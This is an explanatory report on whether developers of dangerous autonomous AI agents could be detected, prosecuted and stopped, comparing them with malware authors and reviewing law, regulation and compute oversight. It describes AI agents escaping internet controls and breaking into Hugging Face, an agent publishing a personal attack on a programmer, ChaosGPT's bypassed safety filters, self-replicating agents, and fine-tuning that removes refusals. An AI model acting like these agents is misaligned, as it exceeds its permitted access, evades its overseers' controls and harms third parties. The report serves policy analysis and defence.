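# Could a rogue developer of dangerous autonomous AI be detected and stopped?

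## Who is a rogue AI developer, and why compare one with a malware author?

A rogue AI developer is a person, group, company or state body that builds or releases autonomous AI knowing that it is likely to cause serious harm, whether or not harm is the aim. This AI is usually an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Much of the concern is about replicators, which are agents that copy themselves to other machines and keep running there without human help.

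Police, regulators and companies have very little experience of finding and stopping rogue AI developers. The closest comparison with a long record is the policing of people who write and run malicious software. That record goes back to 1988, when a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that clogged computers across the early internet.

### Where the definition stops

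The definition requires both a dangerous system and a certain state of mind, and some well-known cases have only one of the two. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. The agent, ChaosGPT, compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls such demonstrations impotent, so ChaosGPT's maker falls outside the definition despite the agent's instructions. The maker had not trained a model, and a rogue developer can also start from one that somebody else built. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

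In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents escaped a well-meaning developer. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents running with reduced safeguards got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward denied that the agent had "gone rogue", saying it had cheated on a task. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research thought the word fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. Both were describing the AI rather than its developer. OpenAI had not meant to release anything, though Woodward also called the containment slightly reckless.

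The border is hard to draw in cases of recklessness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May an internal team saw agents using forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of the agents' activity, and the tests resumed. The people in a company who know about a problem may not be the ones who make the decisions. If the same leaders had understood the danger and continued anyway, OpenAI would have been much closer to knowingly disregarding it.

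Some critics would count far more developers as rogue. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that creating AI systems that could go rogue and kill people is already criminal endangerment, because nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely. Whether or not a court would agree, that standard would make every leading AI company a rogue developer, and the term would no longer distinguish developers who want the harm or are indifferent to it.

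A criminal who only uses a chatbot is outside the definition too. *The AI risk repository* (2024) gives the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, which it classes as deliberate misuse after deployment. The person directs each use, and the harm stops when they stop. If the same person strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, connects it to tools and leaves it running unattended, they have built an agent and may well be a rogue developer.

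A rogue developer is also different from a rogue AI. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who deliberately deploy self-replicating agents from agents that replicate on their own initiative. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) covers only the detection of AI systems outside human control and excludes those that human attackers direct. The categories can overlap. Someone who deliberately releases an agent and then loses or gives up control of it is still a rogue developer.

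### Early writing on deliberately malevolent AI

Most early work on AI safety concerned accidents, but Yampolskiy (2015) tried to shift attention to intent in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. He sorted dangerous systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or through changes the system made to itself), which gives eight pathways. He considered deliberate design the worst and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can build in every fault that others produce by accident. He added that very little could be done about it until the law made it a crime to create malevolent AI on purpose.

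The following year, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) examined only that pathway in *Unethical Research*. Security researchers routinely publish attacks so that defenders can prepare, and Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted AI researchers to do the same, though they withheld design details that would help an attacker. They argued that a malevolent builder benefits when no expert board reviews research proposals and when source code is closed, because closed code lets a project proceed unseen under the protection of trade secrecy or national security. They preferred openness but conceded that published code lets people with little skill convert a safe system into a harmful one. They offered no solution, and open-weight models have since made this a practical problem.

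They list eleven kinds of possible builders, including militaries, governments, corporations, black-hat hackers (people who break into computers illegally), doomsday cults, people who want a place in the history books, and unethical safety researchers seeking funding. The paper stresses how much depends on the number of attempts, but it relies on argument, without data, and doesn't estimate that number.

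The comparison with malware dates from the start of this literature. Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy treats malicious AI as a successor to viruses and worms. In the popular article *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, he proposed containing a dangerous AI much as defenders control self-replicating computer viruses. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) distinguished two forms of abuse: hacking an existing AI system and creating an unethical one from the start.

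*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that human-level AI is possible because brains are biological machines. Bengio expects a computer with human-level learning ability to overtake people, because it can copy itself and pool what the copies learn. If such a system had its own goals and too little regard for human well-being, it would be a potentially rogue AI, which he defines as an autonomous system that could be catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He argues that once the method is public and the hardware affordable, one or a few "genocidal humans" are enough to create one. He observes that violent people have always existed, but individuals have generally lacked the means to cause a catastrophe, and even a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise.

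Bengio also describes ways a rogue AI could arise without malice. An army or a company under competitive pressure may give its agents more autonomy than it can safely manage, and an agent may adopt harmful intermediate goals that nobody set. Deliberate creation is the simplest route because it requires no theory of how well-meant systems go wrong. But the recipe would have to become cheap and accessible, and Bengio acknowledged that no AI that powerful existed when he wrote. His threshold is a threat to a large fraction of humanity, which is much higher than the threshold of serious harm used here for a rogue developer. Someone who built a replicator that emptied bank accounts across a continent would meet the 'serious harm' threshold but not Bengio's.

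More recent work considers a wider range of motives. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine agents that could earn money, buy their own computing, copy themselves and adapt, so that the builder can launch them and leave them to run. They expect people to release such agents for profit, as open-ended experiments, out of ideology or from malice. Conway Research's *Automaton* is a borderline case. It is a freely published program for agents that pay for their own servers, start funded copies of themselves and need no human operator. Its built-in rules forbid harming people, even if the agent would not survive otherwise, but the licence lets anyone alter the code. A publisher who reasonably believes that the rules will hold is not a rogue developer, but someone who removes them and releases the result to commit fraud is. Qu and colleagues found that most existing agents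 of this kind are fragile because they rely on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies.

### Four types of rogue developer

Pistono and Yampolskiy sorted builders largely by motive and role. To an investigator, motive matters less than whether there are people who might talk, money that moves through banks or exchanges, premises to search, and a government willing to act. Sorted this way, builders fall into four types.

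The lone individual probably uses an open-weight model on rented or home hardware. Few people know about the project, so few can report it, but the individual has little money and must do all the work without staff or partners.

A criminal group divides the work among its members. They have to communicate and pay one another, and any of them may later inform on the rest. Most such groups want income, so they must eventually launder the money they steal. A doomsday cult also belongs in this category, although it may have no interest in income.

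A registered company has a legal name, an address, employees, a bank and contracts with suppliers of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models). Regulators can demand documents from it and fine it. It counts as rogue only when its decision-makers know of the danger or knowingly disregard it.

The state-sheltered laboratory is a military or government body, or a private group under a government's protection. Its home country is a safe haven, a country that will neither prosecute nor extradite suspects. Ordinary criminals can live in safe havens too, but the laboratory differs from them because the state backs its work with money, premises or at least deliberate protection.

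### Malware, botnets and takedowns

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of computers without their owners' consent. A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of WannaCry, which exploited weaknesses that its makers had chosen in advance. Defenders could stop worms of that sort by patching, which means installing a software update that closes the weakness. A botnet is a network of infected computers that one operator controls by sending orders from a command server. The author who writes the malware and the operator who runs it are often different people.

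In a hypothetical case, an author writes a program that steals banking passwords and rents it to an operator. The operator emails the program, disguised as an invoice, to thousands of small firms. A bookkeeper opens the attachment, and the program installs itself and contacts the command server, which returns instructions. Over the next month, 40,000 computers join the botnet, and the operator uses the stolen passwords to move money into accounts that accomplices have opened.

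A bank notices the transfers. A security company obtains a copy of the program from one of the victims, takes it apart and finds the internet address of the command server. Investigators then get a court order requiring the hosting company to hand over the server and the domain registrar to redirect the address to the investigators' own machine. This is called a takedown, a coordinated action that seizes or disables the servers, domains or accounts on which a malicious service depends. The infected computers now connect to that machine, so the investigators can count them and warn their owners. But the program stays on each computer until its owner removes it and patches the weakness, and the author may be at home in another country with the source code intact.

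### What the two have in common

People can write malware and assemble dangerous agents in private, with no factory or controlled material for an inspector to find. Both are software, so a copy costs almost nothing. Guan and colleagues point out that when a worm runs its AI model on stolen computers, each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra, and AI companies' refusals and usage limits do not affect it because it uses none of their services. Both malware and agents can also cross borders immediately, while police powers mostly end at the border. Air and colleagues note that defenders must disable every copy of an agent that spreads by itself, because it cannot be contained at a single point, and the same is true of a worm.

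There are large differences between a rogue AI developer and a malware author. Ordinary malware runs unnoticed on almost any office computer, whereas Air and colleagues ran their open-weight models on data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Traditional worms carry fixed methods of attack, while the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues describe generates a new one for each target. A botnet needs orders from its operator, but a self-directed agent may not, so there may be no command server to seize. A malware operator generally stays in touch with the botnet to profit from it, whereas an agent with its own funds could keep running without its builder. Password-stealing malware has hardly any lawful use, but AI agents have many, so possessing or building one is weak evidence of bad intent. A malware author can write a whole program alone, but a rogue developer needs either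 a model that others trained or enough compute to train one. Rogue AI could also do more harm in the worst case, if Bengio is right about what future systems could do. Investigators have also had decades to practise on malware.

### What counts as "detected and stopped"

"Detected and stopped" covers five outcomes, and any of them can happen while others fail.

| Outcome | What has to happen |
|---|---|
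| Noticed before release | Someone outside the project learns of it and recognises the danger while the builder still controls the system |
| Noticed soon after release | Defenders recognise the system as harmful within days or weeks, before most of the damage |
| Author identified | Investigators establish which real person, company or state body is responsible, beyond an online alias |
| Author arrested | Police take into custody that person, or the people responsible within the company or state body |
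| System disabled for good | No working copy remains outside defenders' control, and the system does not return |

The Hugging Face break-in shows that detecting an attack is separate from attribution, the work of establishing who is behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Attribution took only a few days because the developer held the internal records, investigated itself and admitted its agents were responsible. It would likely take longer with a rogue developer, who would not investigate itself or come forward.

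Sometimes the harm is obvious from the start but the agent's owner is unknown. In *Malicious AI*, Schneier (2026) relayed the account of a programmer who had rejected an AI agent's contribution to a widely used software library. The agent then published a personal attack on the programmer, who could not tell whose agent it was. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. Identifying the author in such a case includes finding out how much of the agent's conduct a person had ordered.

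Similarly, arresting a rogue AI developer does not necessarily disable the agents. According to Qu and colleagues, a population of agents survives as long as new copies start up faster than defenders remove old ones. That condition does not depend on whether the developer is free. Arresting a botnet's only operator cuts off its orders, but a self-funding agent of the kind they describe would keep running with its developer in prison.

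## Is building or releasing dangerous autonomous AI a crime?

The main US and British computer-crime laws do not make it an offence simply to build a dangerous AI agent. A developer breaks them by getting into or damaging other people's computers. In Britain and some other countries, it is also an offence to make or supply a tool for that purpose. The lack of an offence for building a dangerous agent can hinder an investigation long before a trial, because police generally need grounds to suspect a particular offence before a court will let them search a home or seize a computer. If no offence fits, police may have to let someone go even when they know that person released a harmful program.

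### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, began writing a worm to show how weak the security of computer networks was. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention. On November 2 he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard his case, set out these facts in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

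Morris designed the worm to skip any machine that already held a copy. He feared that other programmers would fake the signal that a copy was present, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machines. Copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres froze or crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

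Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute on computer crime. The relevant provision, which Congress had added two years before he released his worm, punished anyone who intentionally entered certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $1,000 by damaging data or blocking legitimate use. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

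Morris argued on appeal that the government also had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The judges disagreed, because an earlier version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access alone. Morris also argued that because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, he had at most exceeded his permission to use the network. The judges replied that he had exploited faults in ordinary programs to get in and had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account.

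This ruling would count heavily against someone who deliberately sends a replicator into other people's computers and then argues that it spread further than planned. It would help less against a developer whose agent breaks in without being told to, because prosecutors must still prove that the access was intentional.

### ILOVEYOU

Twelve years later, investigators in the Philippines found a suspect within days but had no law that fitted the case. On May 4, 2000, people around the world began receiving an email with an attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening the attachment started a worm that overwrote files, stole passwords and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. The worm reportedly infected 45 million machines, according to the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*, and the UK Parliament shut down its email for several hours.

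Internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in the apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former computer student in Manila, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. Teachers at his college noticed that the worm resembled a program to steal internet passwords, which he had proposed for his thesis and they had rejected. Agents raided the apartment on May 8 and took 17 diskettes and some telephones but found no computer. Two decades later, de Guzman told the BBC that his mother had hidden his equipment.

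Investigators then looked for an offence to charge and settled on a 1998 law against the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards and passwords, which carried up to 20 years in prison. The justice department's chief counsel ruled it out that same month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*. He reasoned that the law did not mention hacking, and that a hacker wants to destroy files, not defraud anyone. That description fit the worm poorly, because the worm stole passwords. Investigators eventually filed charges under that law and for theft, but prosecutors dismissed them all in August.

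Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, reported that a suitable bill, on electronic commerce, had gone to the Philippine Congress four years earlier. The president signed it in June, weeks after the outbreak, but it could not apply to acts committed before then. According to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*, investigators asked the justice department to revive the case, arguing that prosecutors had ignored the worm's use in breaking into computers. Nobody stood trial. De Guzman has since admitted that he wrote the worm, and says he only wanted free internet access.

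The missing law explains most of this failure, but perhaps not all of it. Prosecutors dropped the theft charge partly for lack of evidence, and without the computer they might have struggled even under a better law. Still, if a legislature waits for the first AI disaster before creating an offence, prosecutors cannot use the new law against the person who caused that disaster.

### Punishing the break-in or punishing the tool

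The CFAA mostly punishes what someone does to a victim's computer. Writing a worm and keeping it private is not an offence under the act unless prosecutors can prove an attempt or a conspiracy. Other laws target the tool itself. The international model is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty that commits its members to punish certain cybercrimes. The Council of Europe, under which states negotiated the treaty, explains in its official commentary that demand for hacking tools can create a black market, so the law should act before anyone uses them. It compares this approach with that of a 1929 treaty on counterfeit money.

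Article 6 covers making, selling, obtaining, distributing and possessing such tools, including computer programs. Its drafters argued at length about dual-use software, which has both lawful and criminal uses. They rejected covering only tools made exclusively for crime, because that would have been almost impossible to prove, and covering every tool, because guilt would then have depended on the owner's intent alone. As a compromise, the article covers programs designed or adapted primarily for committing a computer offence, and requires that the accused specifically intend that use. It exempts tools for authorised security testing. States can opt out of much of the article if they still punish the sale and distribution of stolen passwords and similar access data.

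The Council of Europe expects the primary-purpose test to exclude most dual-use tools. The test would almost certainly exclude a general-purpose AI model, however dangerous the model might be if misused. A copy retrained and equipped to break into computers could count as "adapted" for crime, but a court would have to decide how much adaptation is enough.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further because section 3A, in the official text of *Computer misuse offences*, has no primary-purpose test and applies to any "article", including any program or electronic data. It is an offence to make, adapt or obtain an article intending that somebody will use it for computer misuse, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years.

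Model weights are electronic data, so the wording could cover someone who publishes an agent believing that others will probably use it to break into computers. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, narrows this considerably. Under it, possession alone is not an offence, and a supplier's mere suspicion is not enough. Prosecutors should consider whether the tool has wide legitimate use, and whether the supplier gave it to a closed list of vetted professionals or posted it openly. A popular open-weight model has wide legitimate use, which helps its publisher's case, but the open posting counts against the publisher.

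Both tool laws are also tied to computer offences. They would not cover someone who builds an agent to help make a biological weapon, although other laws might. For an agent that empties bank accounts, the Crown Prosecution Service points to the UK's Fraud Act, under which making or supplying articles for fraud carries up to ten years in prison. Once attacks have happened, prosecutors may not need a tool offence. In *R v Mudd*, a teenager wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic and rented it out to users, who carried out 1.7 million attacks. He admitted unauthorised access, impairment and concealing criminal proceeds. The appeal court set his sentence at 21 months in a young offender institution.

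The main argument for keeping such laws narrow is that broad ones could criminalise honest researchers. A safety team that builds a replicator on its own isolated machines lacks the criminal intention that section 3A requires for making a tool. But security researchers often need to examine systems they don't own, and British law gives them no special defence. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described a government proposal in May 2026 that would protect only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop when they found a weakness, hold a British professional accreditation that about 300 people have, and do the test in person. The government reportedly feared that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The proposal did not address testing by AI agents.

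### What the developer has to know

An AI agent separates a person's decision from the resulting break-in, which makes the person's state of mind harder to prove. Most laws against unauthorised access require that the person knew they were accessing a computer and knew they lacked permission, as Kerr noted in the New York University Law Review. The current CFAA, the U.S. Code's *§ 1030*, bases its penalties for computer damage partly on state of mind. If the harm passes a threshold, such as $5,000 in losses or damage to ten computers, a first offence carries up to ten years in prison for sending out a program and intentionally causing damage, and up to five years for intentional unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage. If the access was intentional but the damage was neither intended nor reckless, the maximum is one year.

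After the Hugging Face break-in, the US law firm Alston & Bird applied the act to three situations in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). The simplest is a user who orders an agent to break into a computer. The firm expects courts to treat this much like any other hacking, because the user has the intent and the agent is the user's tool.

The case is harder when the order is vague. Suppose a developer tells an agent with strong hacking skills to make as much money as possible, and it breaks into a payment company. The firm thinks courts may consider whether the break-in was so foreseeable that deploying the agent amounted to knowing participation. Foreseeability alone looks like a weak basis for a conviction. In Morris's case, the Second Circuit relied on a Senate report that excluded "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access from the offence. A developer who should have foreseen the break-in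 but didn't was careless, so prosecutors would need evidence that the developer actually expected it.

Prosecutors can also prove knowledge through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that Alston & Bird cite, the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A developer who sees signs of break-ins and then forbids staff to look at the agent's records could meet both conditions. The doctrine would not cover a developer who never considered the possibility of break-ins.

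In the firm's last example, a company authorises an agent to look for weaknesses in one network, and the agent gets into someone else's. The access may well be unlawful, but criminal intent is very difficult to prove if nobody could reasonably have anticipated it. Intent is easier to prove if the operator ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions, as a rogue developer, as defined here, is likely to have done. Each publicised escape also makes it harder for later developers to claim that they could not have anticipated their own.

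No criminal case had tested any of this by July 2026. The nearest precedent is a civil suit that Amazon brought against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser agent kept entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, with the customers' consent, after Amazon had withdrawn permission. A court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under existing computer-access law, but put it on hold during an appeal. The law firm Alston & Bird infers that courts may look at the conduct and knowledge of the companies behind an agent, at least in civil cases. California also bars defendants in civil suits from escaping liability solely by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

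Section 4 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), issued in June, tells the US Attorney General to prioritise cases under existing laws against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or to further another crime during such access. It names the CFAA and the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, and expressly includes the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for criminal purposes. The order creates no new offence and leaves the mental-state tests unchanged, so it is most useful against a user who orders an intrusion and of little use against a developer who releases an agent and can plausibly deny expecting a break-in.

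### What AI-specific law adds

The same order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Its section on frontier models, the most capable systems, also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Developers therefore break no rule by staying out of the scheme.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. *EU 'currently assessing'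 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin in December.

Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies, the Commission has no power to act when a dangerous system would be easiest to stop. The act also excludes systems built exclusively for military or national-security purposes, so it does not cover many laboratories sheltered by states. A hidden developer who offers a powerful model in Europe without telling the Commission is breaking the law, but the Commission has to find that developer first, and the act gives it no power of arrest.

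California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models above a very high compute threshold. The largest must publish their safety plans, and all must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest companies. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

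The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI systems without federal testing, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

These measures are useful mainly against registered companies. If such a company lies about an incident, the lie may be easier to prove than an intention to cause harm. A lone individual who modifies an open-weight model is unlikely to reach the state laws' compute thresholds, and a criminal group would not file reports. Criminal law is still the main tool against both.

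### The endangerment argument

The computer scientist David Krueger thinks criminal law already reaches much further. In his Fortune essay mentioned earlier, *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), he treats building AI that could go rogue and kill people as endangerment, and therefore a crime, while no safe method exists. Safety tests don't provide one, he writes, because they can reveal a danger but cannot show that a system is safe. Companies are building such AI anyway, and he rejects the excuse that their competitors do the same. He concludes that prosecution should be an option against anyone who builds these systems or encourages them to go rogue.

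Krueger names no statute. In the United States, the natural candidate is reckless endangerment, a crime defined mostly by state law. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, defines it as recklessly doing something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury. Under the Code, acting recklessly means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave.

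The offence doesn't require intent to harm, so AI companies couldn't defend themselves by saying they don't intend to hurt anyone. Executives who have publicly warned that AI could kill people would find it hard to deny knowing of the risk. They could more easily argue that the risk is justifiable and that their conduct is not a gross departure from normal standards. A company can point to its safety testing, the benefits of its products and a federal government that urges it to build faster.

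Causation is less of an obstacle than in a homicide case, because endangerment doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. Prosecutors must still connect the defendant's act to a real danger. If someone trains a model today, whether it leads to a death some years from now also depends on further research, other people's decisions to deploy it and the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist. A jury could reasonably find that danger too remote. The connection is much more direct if someone has released a replicator that is already interfering with hospital computers.

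Vagueness is probably the most serious problem with Krueger's version. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. "AI that could go rogue and kill people" might describe every leading model or none, depending on which expert testifies. If prosecutors stretched endangerment to cover general AI development, developers would not know what was illegal, and judges would have good reason to leave the question to legislators. The theory is more plausible against a developer who knowingly releases a specific dangerous system after specific warnings.

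Section 3ZA of Britain's Computer Misuse Act punishes unauthorised acts involving computers that cause serious damage or create a significant risk of it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the danger is to human welfare or national security. The section doesn't cover training a model on one's own hardware, because that is not unauthorised.

### The earliest point at which police could act

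Suppose a man in Manchester downloads an open-weight model, planning to turn it into a replicator that breaks into banks. Section 3A covers obtaining a program with that intention, so police with evidence of his plan could arrest him straight after the download. If he were in Ohio, police relying on the CFAA would probably have to wait. Building the replicator at home is a federal attempt only if he intends the crime and has taken a substantial step towards it, and a court might regard private testing as mere preparation. Launching it at a bank would count as an attempt, even if it failed to get in.

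An agreement with an accomplice to commit the offence can amount to conspiracy under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One person cannot conspire alone, so American police may have to wait longer to arrest a lone developer than one with an accomplice.

If his replicator only rented servers and paid for them with honestly earned money, there might be no computer offence in either country. Police could watch it spread and still have no grounds for an arrest until it broke into a computer system, defrauded someone or put people in clear danger. A regulator would also lack the power to act if the developer was below its thresholds.

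Early intervention also depends on proof of intent, and agents may provide more of it than malware does, because the builder usually writes an agent's goal in ordinary language. An instruction to break into a named bank would be damaging evidence. ChaosGPT's instruction to destroy humanity would be harder to use, because it doesn't identify any computer its maker meant to attack.

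## Would anyone notice the project, or the system once it is loose?

Police probably wouldn't learn about the man in Manchester who is building a replicator before he released it. His project needs far less computing power than any legal reporting threshold, and the companies that sell or rent him hardware have no general duty to ask what he is doing with it. A developer who trains a frontier model from scratch is much easier to detect. Detection is more likely after release, because an agent that breaks into computers leaves traces, though victims can take months to find them.

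### How much computing a rogue project needs

European and American lawmakers mostly identify powerful models by counting the arithmetic operations that went into training them. The usual approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count. The formula underestimates reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from the results, because generating each token takes another two operations per parameter.

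Suppose the man takes a model with 30 billion parameters and trains it further on one billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 novels. The training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^20 operations. A data-centre graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so one GPU would need 450,000 seconds, or 125 hours. A rented server with eight of them would finish in under 16 hours and cost a few hundred dollars.

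The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The table compares the man's job with two models trained from scratch and released in 2024, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| Training job | Operations | GPU-hours at the same speed | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 1 billion further tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 | 125 | about 55,000 times below |
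| INTELLECT-1: 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | about 42,000 | about 170 times below |
| Llama 3.1 405B: 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 26 million | about 4 times above |

Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs to train its model, which would have taken about ten weeks at the speed assumed here. Few organisations can pay for that, and many people have to know about it. But Meta then published the weights, so anyone can modify the model without repeating that training. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find new powerful models but almost useless for finding people who modify existing ones. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines reflect this. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

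It is less clear how dangerous 125 GPU-hours of further training can make a model. Such training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, often with far fewer than a billion tokens, and can improve a narrow skill. But it won't turn a mediocre model into a frontier one. The man's prospects therefore depend mostly on how capable the best open-weight models are when he starts.

### Who has to report compute

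A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and neither requires a company to announce a training run before it begins.

For a little over a year, the US federal government required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and to disclose very large computing clusters. President Biden imposed the requirement in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Commerce Department proposal for regular reports never took effect. The federal government now relies on the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. The law firm King & Spalding describes a Senate bill, S.5061, that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier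 models at least 21 days before release. Like the EU's rules, the bill would not help find a developer who stayed hidden.

### Cloud customer checks

Cloud companies are better placed than any government to notice a hidden developer, since they know how many GPUs a customer rents and for how long. Unlike banks, American cloud companies have no general duty to verify who their customers are, although Democrats and Republicans have both tried to create one.

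In January 2021 Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal three years later. It would have required providers to run a customer identification programme and to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that foreign resellers would need an identification programme too. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists the measure as proposed and not enacted, and the department has never finalised it.

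Under the proposal, which covered only foreigners, an American provider would have had to check the Manchester man's identity but not that of a man in Ohio. The check would not have shown what a customer was training. It would mainly have helped investigators find out later who had rented a particular server.

Congress and the Commerce Department have since concentrated on China. American export law restricts the sale of advanced chips, but the Bureau has held since 2009 that it cannot control cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau clear authority over such rentals. It has passed the House, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still moving through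 Congress in late July. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that the act can succeed only if cloud companies also run effective customer checks. A separate bill, which *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security put a rule into force without waiting for Congress. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with the problem of cloud services by regulating the chips inside the data centre. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or other listed countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including their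 indirect owners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a Chinese parent company is enough to bring a customer under the rule.

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing performance, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. An H100 rates at 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The man's eight GPUs come to about 1% of that, and he isn't a Chinese company. An earlier rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), is similarly narrow. It allows certain chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

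The rule could expose a large laboratory that rents computing power through a front company. Cloud companies decide for themselves how much to check their other customers, and their usual concern is whether those customers will pay.

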